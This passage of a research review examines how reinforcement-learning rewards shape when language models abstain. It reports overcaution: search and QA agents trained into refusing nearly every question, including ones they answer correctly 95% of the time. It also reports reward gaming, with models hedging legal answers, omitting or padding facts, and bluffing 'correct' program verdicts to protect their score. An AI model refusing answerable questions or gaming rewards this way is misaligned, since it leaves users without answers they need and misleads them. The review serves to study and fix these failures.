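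| Courage factor | Break-even success rate | From scratch: correct | From scratch: refused | From scratch: precision | Prepared: correct | Prepared: refused | Prepared: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 44.1% | 26.9% | 58.1% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
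| 0.2 | 25% | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 48.7% | 10.4% | 53.7% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |

AWA-RL avoided collapse at every setting, even without preparation. At g = 0.2, the prepared agent gave 18 fewer answers per 100 questions than the agent that earned nothing for refusing, but only 2.3 fewer correct ones. About 13% of the withheld answers would have been right, well below the 25% break-even rate, so the prepared agent showed little sign of excess caution on average.

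At g = 1, the agent trained from scratch got 32.2% of the questions right, compared with 49.3% without a reward for refusing. About half of the answers it withheld would have been correct. Caution doesn't explain the whole drop, because the agent trained with g = 0.5 refused slightly more often and still got more questions right. The agent at g = 1 must also have been worse at finding answers. High rewards for refusing early in training seem to have stopped it from learning to search well. The prepared agent at g = 1 had a precision of 73.8%, and only about a quarter of the answers it withheld would have been right.

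The AWA-RL team prefer g = 0.2 because it gives the highest RA-F1, their combined measure of accuracy and precision. RA-F1 is the number of correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers, wrong answers and half the refusals, so a refusal counts as half an error. At the prepared agent's score of 0.585, answering one more question raises RA-F1 if the chance of being right is above about 29%, which is close to the break-even rate at g = 0.2. The three-way reward favours answering only when that chance is above 50%. Under that reward, g = 1 would be better for the prepared agent, scoring 29.9 points per 100 questions against 25.0 for g = 0.2. So g = 0.2 is the best setting only for users who would accept answers with a fairly low chance of being right.

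When an agent has already learned to search, AWA-RL has only a small advantage over a fixed refusal reward. A courage factor of 0.25 and a fixed refusal reward of 0.2 gave similar refusal rates, but AWA-RL got about two more questions right per 100. The difference nearly disappears at higher refusal rates. Under the three-way reward, AWA-RL with g = 1 scored 29.9 points, and a fixed refusal reward of 0.6 scored 29.7. AWA-RL matters most when the agent has not yet learned to search, because a fixed refusal reward can then prevent it from learning at all.

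The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. With g at 0.2, the prepared agent's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 59.1% to 50.8%, and it refused 34.1% of the questions. On MuSiQue, which was much harder for the agent, it refused only 13.7% and its accuracy stayed at about 39%. The agent trained from scratch instead refused more questions on MuSiQue (38.7%) than on 2WikiMultiHopQA (16.3%). The same courage factor can thus make agents cautious on different benchmarks, probably depending on what they learned beforehand.

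A refusal can also be reasonable when the benchmark lists an answer. For one MuSiQue question, the agent had to find how many miles of highways there are in the city where China's Yongle Emperor greeted a certain guest. It searched six times and identified the city as Nanjing, but the passage it found read "there are of highways", with the number missing. It considered guessing 210 miles, then refused. The listed answer is 140 miles, so the guess would have been wrong.

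### Untested settings and unequal refusals

The AWA-RL team tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and only on questions requiring several Wikipedia facts. Agents that use other tools may behave differently. The courage factor also has to be tuned by hand for each model and set of questions. The team chose 0.2 using the evaluation questions themselves, so it may work slightly less well on new ones.

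Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In two sets of runs with no unanswerable questions and no reward for refusing, the unprepared agent's accuracy was 47.2% and 49.3%. That 2.1-point gap is about as large as the drop in the prepared agent's accuracy at g = 0.2.

The team estimate p only once, before abstention training begins, so the estimates can become outdated, as R-Tuning's labels can. The batch correction can reduce refusals overall, but it can't identify which questions the agent has improved on.

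Rewarding refusals more on difficult questions can also serve some users worse than others. With g at 0.2, the base reward for refusing is about 0.10 when p is 0.6 and 0.37 when p is 0.1. The AWA-RL team warn that language models often do worse on minority cultures, under-represented groups and languages with little training data. An agent might repeatedly tell people who ask about these subjects that there is "not enough information". The team did not measure whether this happened.

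*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) suggests how large such a gap could be. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, even when it answered those it was most confident about first. The models were less accurate in these languages, and their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Rescaling the confidence scores to match actual accuracy did not help, because it left the order of the questions unchanged. These models had no search tool and no training in abstention, so the figure doesn't measure AWA-RL's effect.

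Holding every group to the same maximum error rate wouldn't remove the inequality, because a group for which the model makes more errors would then receive fewer answers, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), abstention can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. Lowering the threshold for a poorly served group would give its members more answers but also more errors, so a developer would need to track both for each group.

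Better search material could reduce refusals without that trade-off. In the Nanjing example, the agent had found the right article, and it probably could have answered from an intact copy.

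## Models that stop answering questions they can solve

The search agent that refused 99.9% of questions for a reward of 0.05 was far more cautious than that reward could justify. Che and colleagues prove that, even with a sensible scoring rule, a model trained step by step towards a higher score can drift towards refusing every question, even those that it nearly always gets right and that a rational agent would answer.

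### Why the push to answer fades

Suppose a model decides whether to answer a question before it writes an answer. It answers with probability s(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where s is the logistic function and v is the log-odds of answering. The model answers half the time when v is 0 and about 1% of the time when v is −4.6.

The model answers a question with probability s(v), where s is the logistic function and v is a value adjusted by training. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right earns an average of m = (1 + L)p − L points per answer. Its expected score is therefore s(v) × m, and training moves v in proportion to the slope of this score, s′(v) × m. The factor s′(v) equals s(v)(1 − s(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and shrinks towards zero as answers become rare. When the model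 rarely answers, training has few answers to reward, so it raises v slowly even if answering would improve the score.

The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour, doesn't reliably prevent this, because its pull also weakens as the model answers less often. The pull on v is β × s′(v) × (v₀ − v), where v₀ is the starting value and β is the size of the penalty. As the model answers less, v₀ − v grows, but s′(v) shrinks much faster.

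In the table's example, L is 4.5, so the threshold is 82%. The model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 25% on hard ones, and it initially answered 99% of the time. β is 0.001, as in Wei and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues. Positive numbers indicate a push towards answering.

| Chance of answering | s′(v) | Push from an easy question | Push from a hard question | Pull of the KL penalty |
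|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | +0.18 | −0.78 | +0.001 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | +0.007 | −0.031 | +0.00009 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | +0.00007 | −0.0003 | +0.000001 |

The KL penalty is also too small to prevent total abstention. For a model that began by answering 88% of the time, the divergence at total abstention is about 2.1, so the penalty is 0.002 points per question when β is 0.001. Using a model calibrated to benchmark scores, Che and colleagues calculate that total abstention scores better than this starting behaviour unless β exceeds 0.116. They give the usual range of β as 0.001 to 0.05.

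The KL penalty's effect on abstention depends on the direction in which developers measure the divergence. The usual version averages over the current model's responses, so answers count for less as the model stops giving them. The reverse version averages over the starting model's responses and grows without limit as the current model stops giving them, which would keep the answering rate above a floor roughly proportional to β. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, weakens in the same way as the usual KL penalty.

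### Three conditions for collapse

In the class of learners that Che and colleagues analyse, three conditions must all hold for a model to collapse, meaning that it stops answering even questions it can solve. Answering every question must lose points on average. The decision to answer must depend on a limited signal shared by all questions. Abstaining must be a separate action that the model can choose.

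Answering everything loses points when the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold. In one simulation, the learner was right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 55%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and the trained learner did as well as the best possible policy. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 82%, and the learner answered nothing after 10,000 units of training time. When the learner had a good internal signal of which questions it knew, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of all questions.

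In the simulation, the learner gives each question a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds a constant to get v. The weight and constant are the same for all questions, so when a hard question pushes the constant down, the model also becomes less likely to answer easy questions. In the table's example, with four hard questions for every easy one, the hard questions together push about 17 times as strongly as the easy one.

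The learner could escape by separating easy questions from hard ones. For it to answer easy questions 99% of the time and hard ones 1% of the time, their values of v must differ by 9.2. Since the signal lies between 0 and 1, the weight must be at least 9.2. But once answers are rare, the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, and it reaches only about 3.9 by time 10,000 on a curve fitted to one simulation. The simplified learner described earlier, which has a separate v for every question, avoids the problem. So does a learner whose signal has no upper limit, although it may take a long time to recover.

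When abstaining is a separate action, it earns 0 whether or not the model knew the answer, so a model that abstains learns nothing about what it could have answered. Che and colleagues propose removing this action from training by requiring an answer and a stated confidence every time.

Developers can check the average-accuracy condition before training. If a model is right 60% of the time when it answers everything, a penalty below 1.5 keeps the threshold below its average accuracy. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90% certainty, which would put the same model at risk of abstaining on questions it can solve. The highest safe penalty therefore depends on both the model and the questions, and it is harder to stay below it when high stakes call for a large penalty.

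### A training curve that looks like progress

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard and 20% are easy, with the same accuracies as in the table. A model that answers everything loses about 2.36 points per question. If it answers only 10% of each kind, it loses 0.24, and at 1% it loses 0.02. As the model answers fewer questions, its average reward rises steadily and levels off near zero, so its reward curve looks much like that of a successful training run.

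An ideal agent would answer only the easy questions and earn about 0.15 points per question. A model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing gets about 94% of the possible improvement in reward, so the reward curve barely shows the loss of every correct answer to the easy questions.

The push on v fades as answers become rare, because s′(v) is then almost equal to the chance of answering. This makes v fall at a speed proportional to that chance, so both the chance of answering and the average loss shrink roughly in inverse proportion to training time. Training ten times longer leaves about a tenth of the loss. A developer who plots only the average reward can't distinguish this from learning to abstain well, but would see the difference at once in a plot of coverage on easy questions.

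In theory, the plateau eventually ends. As the weight slowly grows, the few remaining answers shift towards easy questions, and the average reward eventually becomes positive. In the simulation with a penalty of 4.5 and a KL penalty strength β of 0.001, this happened at about time 11,500. Changing β made little difference: the time was about 8,700 with β ten times larger and about 11,800 with β ten times smaller. A user who always received the model's more probable choice would have seen no answers until some time between 30,000 and 50,000.

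Improving the model's accuracy could also end the collapse by making it worthwhile to answer everything, but a model that answers almost no questions gets hardly any practice. In a simulation that let accuracy on every question rise as high as 95%, the model still collapsed before its accuracy rose enough. Average accuracy had to rise by 27 percentage points to make answering everything worthwhile, but it had risen by only about half a point when the average reward returned to zero.

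### How GRPO changes the penalty

All of this holds without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but that division changes the collapse and the threshold. How it changes them depends on how many responses in a group are answers.

When a group contains several answers, normalised training still favours answering above the intended threshold. But it speeds up the decline in answering, and the average loss shrinks roughly with the square of training time. Past a certain point, a harsher penalty hardly speeds up the decline, because it also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

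The threshold changes once the chance of answering falls well below 1/G, where G is the group size. Nearly every group that contains an answer then contains exactly one, as in the earlier example of one wrong answer among seven abstentions. If that answer earns r points and the G − 1 abstentions earn 0, the average is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, the average push toward answering is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, the same as under a penalty of 1. The threshold under a penalty of 4.5 therefore falls from 82% certainty to 50%.

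If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should always decline. Training pushes the model towards declining while answers are common, but back towards answering once they are rare. If nothing else interferes, the model settles at an answering rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. The group size therefore determines how often the model answers, and the size of the penalty has little influence.

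With penalties below 1, the distortion makes a model that rarely answers more cautious than it should be under the rule. For example, a penalty of 0.25 should make answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 20%, but when answers are rare, training discourages any answer with less than a 50% chance.

The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for abstaining. Suppose errors lose 1 point and abstentions lose 0.5, which should set the threshold at 25%. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is still about +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, so the threshold stays at 50% and the existing excess caution remains. This holds for any abstention penalty smaller than the penalty for an error. A developer who adds such a penalty because a model has stopped answering may therefore get much less extra answering than the threshold formula implies.

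Che and colleagues checked these predictions with a four-parameter decision rule that used a signal from a real language model and a bank of pre-graded answers. They tried penalties of 1, 4 and 9, and the size of the penalty made no difference at any answering rate they tested below about 1/G, where G is the group size. Raising G from 64 to 256 lowered this threshold by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

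Discarding uninformative groups doesn't solve the problem. If a model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the reward has no effect on the model in those groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples new ones until it has a full batch of useful groups. Each update moves the model further but requires about 125 times as many responses. For a given number of sampled responses, the expected push from the reward is the same, while the KL penalty is weaker because it acts once per update and there are fewer updates.

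### The forced-answer experiment

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Before training, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right about 15–35% of the time, and the other 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. Each error carried a penalty of 4.5 points, so answering every question led to a large net loss.

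The model began each reply with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. They trained the model with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion specific to GRPO can't have caused what followed.

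In three runs with different random seeds, the median probability of answering the 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to below 0.00002 after 8,000 steps. If the model responded eight times to a question at the final median, at least one response would contain an answer in about one in 8,000 such groups in the run with the highest median, and in fewer than one in 300,000 in the run with the lowest.

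When the researchers forced the model to answer each question 256 times, it was still right 94–97% of the time. At 95% accuracy, an answer under this rule earns about 0.7 points on average, so the model was giving up a good score on nearly every easy question. In each run, accuracy was demonstrably above the 82% threshold at every check for 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, so the model could not have been right to decline a large share of them.

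This is among the clearest evidence that training can produce excess caution, because the reward rule favoured answering the easy questions. Abstaining earned nothing, and nobody had adjusted the reward to make the model more or less cautious.

To isolate the cause, the researchers ran a control with the same questions and random numbers, but removed the effect of rewards on hard questions while keeping the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs, so losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. The control tested only whether the rewards on hard questions were responsible, not whether the model's internal signal is limited in the way the theory assumes.

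The researchers also measured how strongly the reward and the KL penalty were still pushing the model at the end of training. On a fixed batch of questions, the push from the reward was exactly zero in the collapsed models, and the push from the KL penalty was below 0.000000001. In the control run at the same step, the push from the reward was 108.

The automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong, which could have made abstaining look better than it was. A manual check of 3,600 gradings found that the model answered about 30–35% of the hard questions correctly, compared with the 23% originally measured. With this correction, its average accuracy over all training questions was about 46%, still far below 82%.

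### Late recovery in a larger model

The same experiment began differently with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that was already cautious. With the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its median probability of answering the easy test questions was 0.555.

The model's chance of answering still collapsed within ten steps, then stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median chance was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model continued to refuse many easy questions. In the control run, the median rose from 0.555 to 0.930 within ten steps and soon reached 1.000.

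The recovery supports the prediction that the plateau is temporary, but it comes from a single run, and the smaller model showed no recovery in the same number of steps. The logic-puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 may have gone through a shorter version of the same plateau and recovery, when its abstention on easy puzzles rose sharply and then fell back. A developer who stopped that run at its worst point would have mistaken a temporary dip in answering for a collapse.

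Waiting for the 7B model to recover would have used a lot of compute, since it hardly answered anything for about three-quarters of its training. No one could have predicted from the reward curve when it would recover.

### How far the explanation reaches

Che and colleagues tested two models from one family, on short questions they had chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Each reply began with a two-word choice, which is unusual. Most models can begin to reason and then decline, or refuse in many different wordings, and the researchers didn't test such free-form refusals. Their theorems don't fully cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to write answers and refusals, but their experiments do. The theory also omits several common details of training, such as limits on the size of each update.

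Letting a model refuse in its own words doesn't seem to prevent collapse. In the KARL experiments, Gao and colleagues allowed Llama-3.1-8B to do this, and the three-way reward still drove it to total abstention at the smallest batch size. Before training, its answers lost points on average, as the theory requires. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model's accuracy rose above the 50% threshold. It could therefore have learned to gain points by answering, but under the three-way reward it stopped answering before it learned to do so.

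That experiment used GRPO, though, and GRPO's bias towards abstaining in groups without a correct answer may also have had an effect, so it is hard to tell how much each mechanism contributed. The theory also describes average updates and has no term for batch size, so it doesn't explain why larger batches did less harm.

TruthRL and TIAR used the three-way reward without collapsing, and Che and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. First, both methods set the penalty at 1, so it makes no difference that GRPO replaces the penalty. Second, the developers had selected the training questions or supplied documents with them, so answering probably didn't lose points on average. Third, where answering does lose points, a collapse would appear as a rising average reward over a typical training run.

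The point about training questions is the most convincing. Before training, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues used for TruthRL earned points on average by answering when it was given web pages. Their rule-based checker provides a rough test of the opposite case. It probably made answering appear to lose points, and the model trained with it abstained on nearly everything.

The other two reasons explain less. A penalty of 1 removes the distortion of the threshold, but it doesn't prevent collapse when average accuracy is below 50%. The remark about rising rewards doesn't fit TruthRL's main result, because the TruthRL model still answered most questions and got most of those right.

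TruthRL's results without web pages are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Llama was right on 40.1% of CRAG questions and wrong on 44.5% before training, and training that rewarded only correct answers raised its accuracy to just 42.8%. If Wei and colleagues also trained the TruthRL version without web pages, answering every question would have lost points throughout training. Yet that version abstained on only 45.0% of questions, answering 38.7% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. Compared with the model trained only on correctness, it withheld 45 answers per 100 questions, of which only about 9% would have been right.

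This doesn't refute the theory, because answering at a loss is necessary but not sufficient for collapse. Llama may have had a better internal signal of what it knew than the theory assumes. Training may also have been too short. Pan and colleagues trained TIAR for 20 steps, and if TruthRL used the same 656 questions, one to three passes in batches of 64 would take about 10 to 30 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed in ten steps, but the counts aren't directly comparable because step size can differ greatly between experiments. Longer runs on the questions without web pages, with regular checks of coverage and forced answers, could show whether TruthRL avoids the collapse or only stops before it.

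## Legal and long answers that never commit

A model can leave a question unanswered without writing "I don't know". It may discuss the subject at length without reaching a conclusion, hedge with a probability near 50%, or leave out every detail it could get wrong. A reward can encourage this even if its designers weren't thinking about abstention.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The prompt told the model to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward depended only on the number of citations, legal terms and words, not on whether the model answered. They measured each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped it at 3 in either direction, and weighted citations at 1, legal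 terms at 0.7 and length at 0.3.

These are the results on 320 questions that the model had not seen in training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
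| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell because the trained model stopped including an answer line. In one example about a contract, the untrained model replied "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause and gave no answer line. The grader looked only for that line, so a reply that stated its conclusion elsewhere also counted as unanswered.

The higher accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that the model kept its ability, because it is based on only 35 answers, 23 of them correct. Just over half of those answers came from two of the 16 tasks. On the same mix of tasks, the untrained model would have got 20 or 21 right. In a smaller test of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right.

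The missing answers weren't worth much either. The trained model gave 253 fewer answers than the untrained one and 137 fewer correct ones, so about 54% of the missing answers would have been right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Under the three-way reward, the model's score would fall only from 10 to about 3 points per 100 questions, though a model that was better at these questions would have lost far more.

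### Whether silence was the best strategy

Sahoo and Shenk argue that not committing is the best response to this reward, not a fault in the training. Their proof assumes that a model can write equally long text, with as many citations and legal terms, whether or not it adds an answer line. Under that assumption, a model that never answers scores as high as one that answers in the same style, and higher than one that sometimes replies with a bare "Answer: Yes", which is very short and has no citations. They estimate that a bare answer scores about −1.1, while replies in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

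However, the proof shows that this reward penalizes short replies, not commitment. A long essay gets the same reward whether or not it ends with "Answer: Yes", so the reward gives the model no reason to drop that line. The untrained model included the line 90% of the time, and equal rewards cannot explain why the trained model stopped including it.

The likely explanation is the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) on each reply. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, or roughly 400 tokens. Since the prompt put the answer last, a reply that reached the limit was cut off before the answer line.

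Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing or ran out of room. The size of the incentives suggests it ran out of room. Under their reward, stopping ten words early to fit in an answer lowers the score by only about 0.05 points, so the model had little incentive to avoid answering, but it also had no incentive to finish in time. If this explanation is right, the experiment is at most a borderline case of strategic abstention, because the model was rewarded for length and failed to answer as a side effect.

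The researchers suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. If the answer lines return, the old limit was cutting them off. If the model ends its replies before the new limit without answering, it has learned not to commit. But the replies might grow to fill the new limit, and then the test would not show which explanation is right. A cleaner test would be to train another model with a limit of, say, 600 tokens, so that a reply could earn the full reward for length and still have room for an answer. If the answer lines disappeared again, the limit could not be the cause.

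### Fixes that remain untested

Sahoo and Shenk propose several changes to the reward but test none. One adds a correctness term, the three-way reward multiplied by a weight w. Adding an answer line to any given text then raises the expected reward whenever the model is more than 50% sure. They calculate that w must exceed about 2 for a bare correct answer to score as well as a long reply without an answer.

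That figure applies only if the answer is certain to be right. A model that is right 55.6% of the time gains an average of 0.11w by answering, so w would have to be about 19 for a bare answer to outscore a long non-answer. But the model can also include an answer in a long reply. With w at 1, giving up ten words to make room for the answer loses 0.05 points and gains 0.11 on average. A weight below 2 could therefore restore the answer line, although style would still dominate the reward, since one extra citation earned at least 0.8 points.

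Another proposal is to deduct about 0.5 points for a missing answer. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the deduction is ten times what a model loses by leaving room for the answer line. However, a model could avoid the deduction by writing "Answer: Yes" every time, so it would restore answers without improving them. The deduction would also need to be in place from the start of training, because the trained model gave no answer in 20 attempts on eight of the 16 tasks, and a deduction that applies equally to every reply in a group has no effect under GRPO.

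The easiest changes are to ask for the answer first and to stop rewarding extra length before replies reach the token limit. Either should keep the limit from cutting off the answer. But answering first makes the model commit before it has worked through the question. Neither change rewards correct answers, so a developer would still need a reward term for correctness. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest rewarding only citations that appear in a case-law database, which would discourage invented cases but wouldn't affect whether the model answers.

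### Leaving facts out of long answers

A biography may contain dozens of factual claims, and a model can abstain on any of them by leaving it out, or partly abstain by making it vaguer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a series of steps from a specific claim to silence. A model unsure of someone's exact date of birth could give the month and year, only the year, or nothing. The paper's example of a missed opportunity to be less specific is Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly claimed in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

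How strongly a reward encourages omission depends on how it combines the scores of individual claims. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. If the claims in an answer have an average 80% chance of being true, adding one with a 75% chance lowers the expected reward. Removing the weakest claim raises the average, which can make the next weakest worth removing too, so the expected reward is highest when the answer contains only the claim the model is surest of.

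Scoring each claim by a fixed number of points avoids this. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave 2 points for each true claim and took away 3 for each false one. Including a claim then raises the expected score whenever it is more than 60% likely to be true, however accurate the rest of the answer is. Because checking every claim during training was too slow, they trained a second model to estimate the score.

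Their trained model wrote less detailed biographies and plot summaries on unfamiliar subjects. Its summary of the film *The Whales of August* mentioned only two elderly sisters living together in Maine, while a model trained by imitation named a town and both characters. Their model still gave at least as many true facts as the imitation-trained model and far fewer false ones, so the loss of detail was not a sign of excess caution. However, this result depended on the second model's estimates. When the second model overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects, the trained model wrote many more false facts and about the same number of true ones.

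Rewarding the share of true claims had a worse side effect in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). The reward lowered the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares the quality of answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers found that the model had started making general statements that were trivially true. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), human raters also found a model's answers vaguer overall after training meant to make them more factual.

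Chen, Asai and colleagues then tried an all-or-nothing reward, which gives 1 point if a checker finds no error in the answer and 0 otherwise. In theory this encourages omission even more, because an extra claim can only lower the chance of a perfect answer. But nearly everything the model left out was wrong. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9.

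The KL penalty seems to have prevented worse omissions. When the researchers used a weak penalty, the model gave short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty avoided this. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, so the model might have left out more if it had trained for longer.

### Paying for detail

Developers can also counter omission by rewarding the amount of information in an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compared a reward for the share of true claims with one that also counted the number of claims. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on several sets of prompts for long factual answers. In these results, precision is the share of claims that outside sources support, and recall is the number of supported claims as a share of a target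 (32 for LongWiki and 64 for the other two):

| Reward | LongWiki: recall | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: recall | LongFact: precision | Factory: recall | Factory: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50.3% | 53.2% | 40.3% | 76.0% | 13.8% | 28.6% |
| Share of true claims | 47.2% | 64.7% | 40.6% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 35.1% |
| Share of true claims and number of claims | 61.6% | 56.8% | 65.2% | 75.7% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

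Rewarding only the share of true claims reduced recall on LongWiki but not on LongFact or Factory, so omission was milder here than Li and colleagues' description of a "less-is-better" strategy suggests. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised recall on all three sets. Compared with the precision-only reward, it lowered precision by 7.9 percentage points on LongWiki and 2.3 on LongFact, but raised it by 1.0 on Factory. Precision remained close to or above its level before training on all three.

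The value of the extra detail depended on the subject. Roughly 72% of the added claims were true on LongFact, but only about 40% were true on LongWiki and Factory, where a model with a threshold of 50% would have done better to leave most of them out. These percentages are estimates from averages across answers.

Omission was more severe when Li and colleagues trained a model with no earlier fine-tuning and rewarded it only for claims that a second model judged likely to be true. Recall on LongWiki fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, while precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. About 30% of the dropped claims would have been true, so most of the omissions were sensible under a rule of stating only claims that are at least 50% likely to be true. The researchers then added a reward for covering a checklist of Wikipedia-supported facts that the model had produced before training. With the two rewards together,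 recall was 68.1% and precision was 55.2%, both higher than before training.

A reward for detail can also lead to padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward equal to the number of true claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. An answer with a single true claim and no false ones scores 0.5, and an answer with ten scores 0.91, so this reward already favours longer answers. Training with it raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7% and the number of true claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0, but a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. With an extra reward for detail, precision rose to 74.5% and true claims to 38.3, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time.

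The model had learned to add true but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many facts about immigration law. It abstained on most of the question, even though its answer was long and accurate.

This problem largely disappeared when training rewarded answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. The new model had a precision of 68.1%, gave 29.0 true claims per answer, and won 54.4% of comparisons. Adding a large reward for detail then raised true claims to 44.2 and lowered precision only slightly, to 67.0%, but it made the answers less useful, and the model won just 45.7% of comparisons.

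Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce these gains with a tenth of the training. In their run, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This result doesn't show that the method fails with longer training.

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), Amatya and colleagues also compare several methods and show that precision alone can be misleading. A model trained with FAITH, a method that favours very short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But it gave an average of only 0.4 true claims per biography, compared with the untrained model's 12.0. On another set of prompts, most of its replies contained no checkable claims. Counting those replies as zero gave a precision of 10.1%, while leaving them out gave 78.1%. Amatya and colleagues therefore recommend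 reporting precision together with how much specific information an answer keeps, since vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy.

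## Program checking: paying for the risky verdict

A model that reviews a computer program can call it correct or buggy, but only "buggy" is easy to prove. One input that produces a wrong output proves that the program has a bug, whereas no number of passed tests proves that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what a model learns from a reward with this imbalance. The model receives a fixed reward b for the verdict "correct", whether or not it is true. For the verdict "buggy", it receives r if it also gives a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program fails, and nothing otherwise.

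One of the programs should return the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time. The correct formula is a + (n − 1)d, but the buggy version uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the buggy version returns 7 instead of 9, so a model that gives this input earns r. Answering "correct" earns b whether or not the program has the bug.

### A safe verdict that can be false

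On a buggy program, answering "correct" serves the same purpose as answering "I don't know", because it earns a reward without risking a failed attempt. But "correct" is a false statement in that case, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff, whereas "I don't know" makes no claim about the question. A model that answers "correct" to avoid the risk protects its score, but its user would consider it careless. "Correct" is also the right verdict on a sound program, so a developer who discourages it also discourages some right answers.

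Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work when the program is buggy. An attempt then earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so attempts pay better when

pr/b > 1.

This is Chow's rule again, with an answering threshold of b/r. Suppose b is 0.3 and p is 0.75. If r is 0.5, an attempt earns 0.375 on average, more than the 0.3 from bluffing, so the model should look for bugs. If r is 0.36, an attempt earns 0.27 on average, so bluffing earns more.

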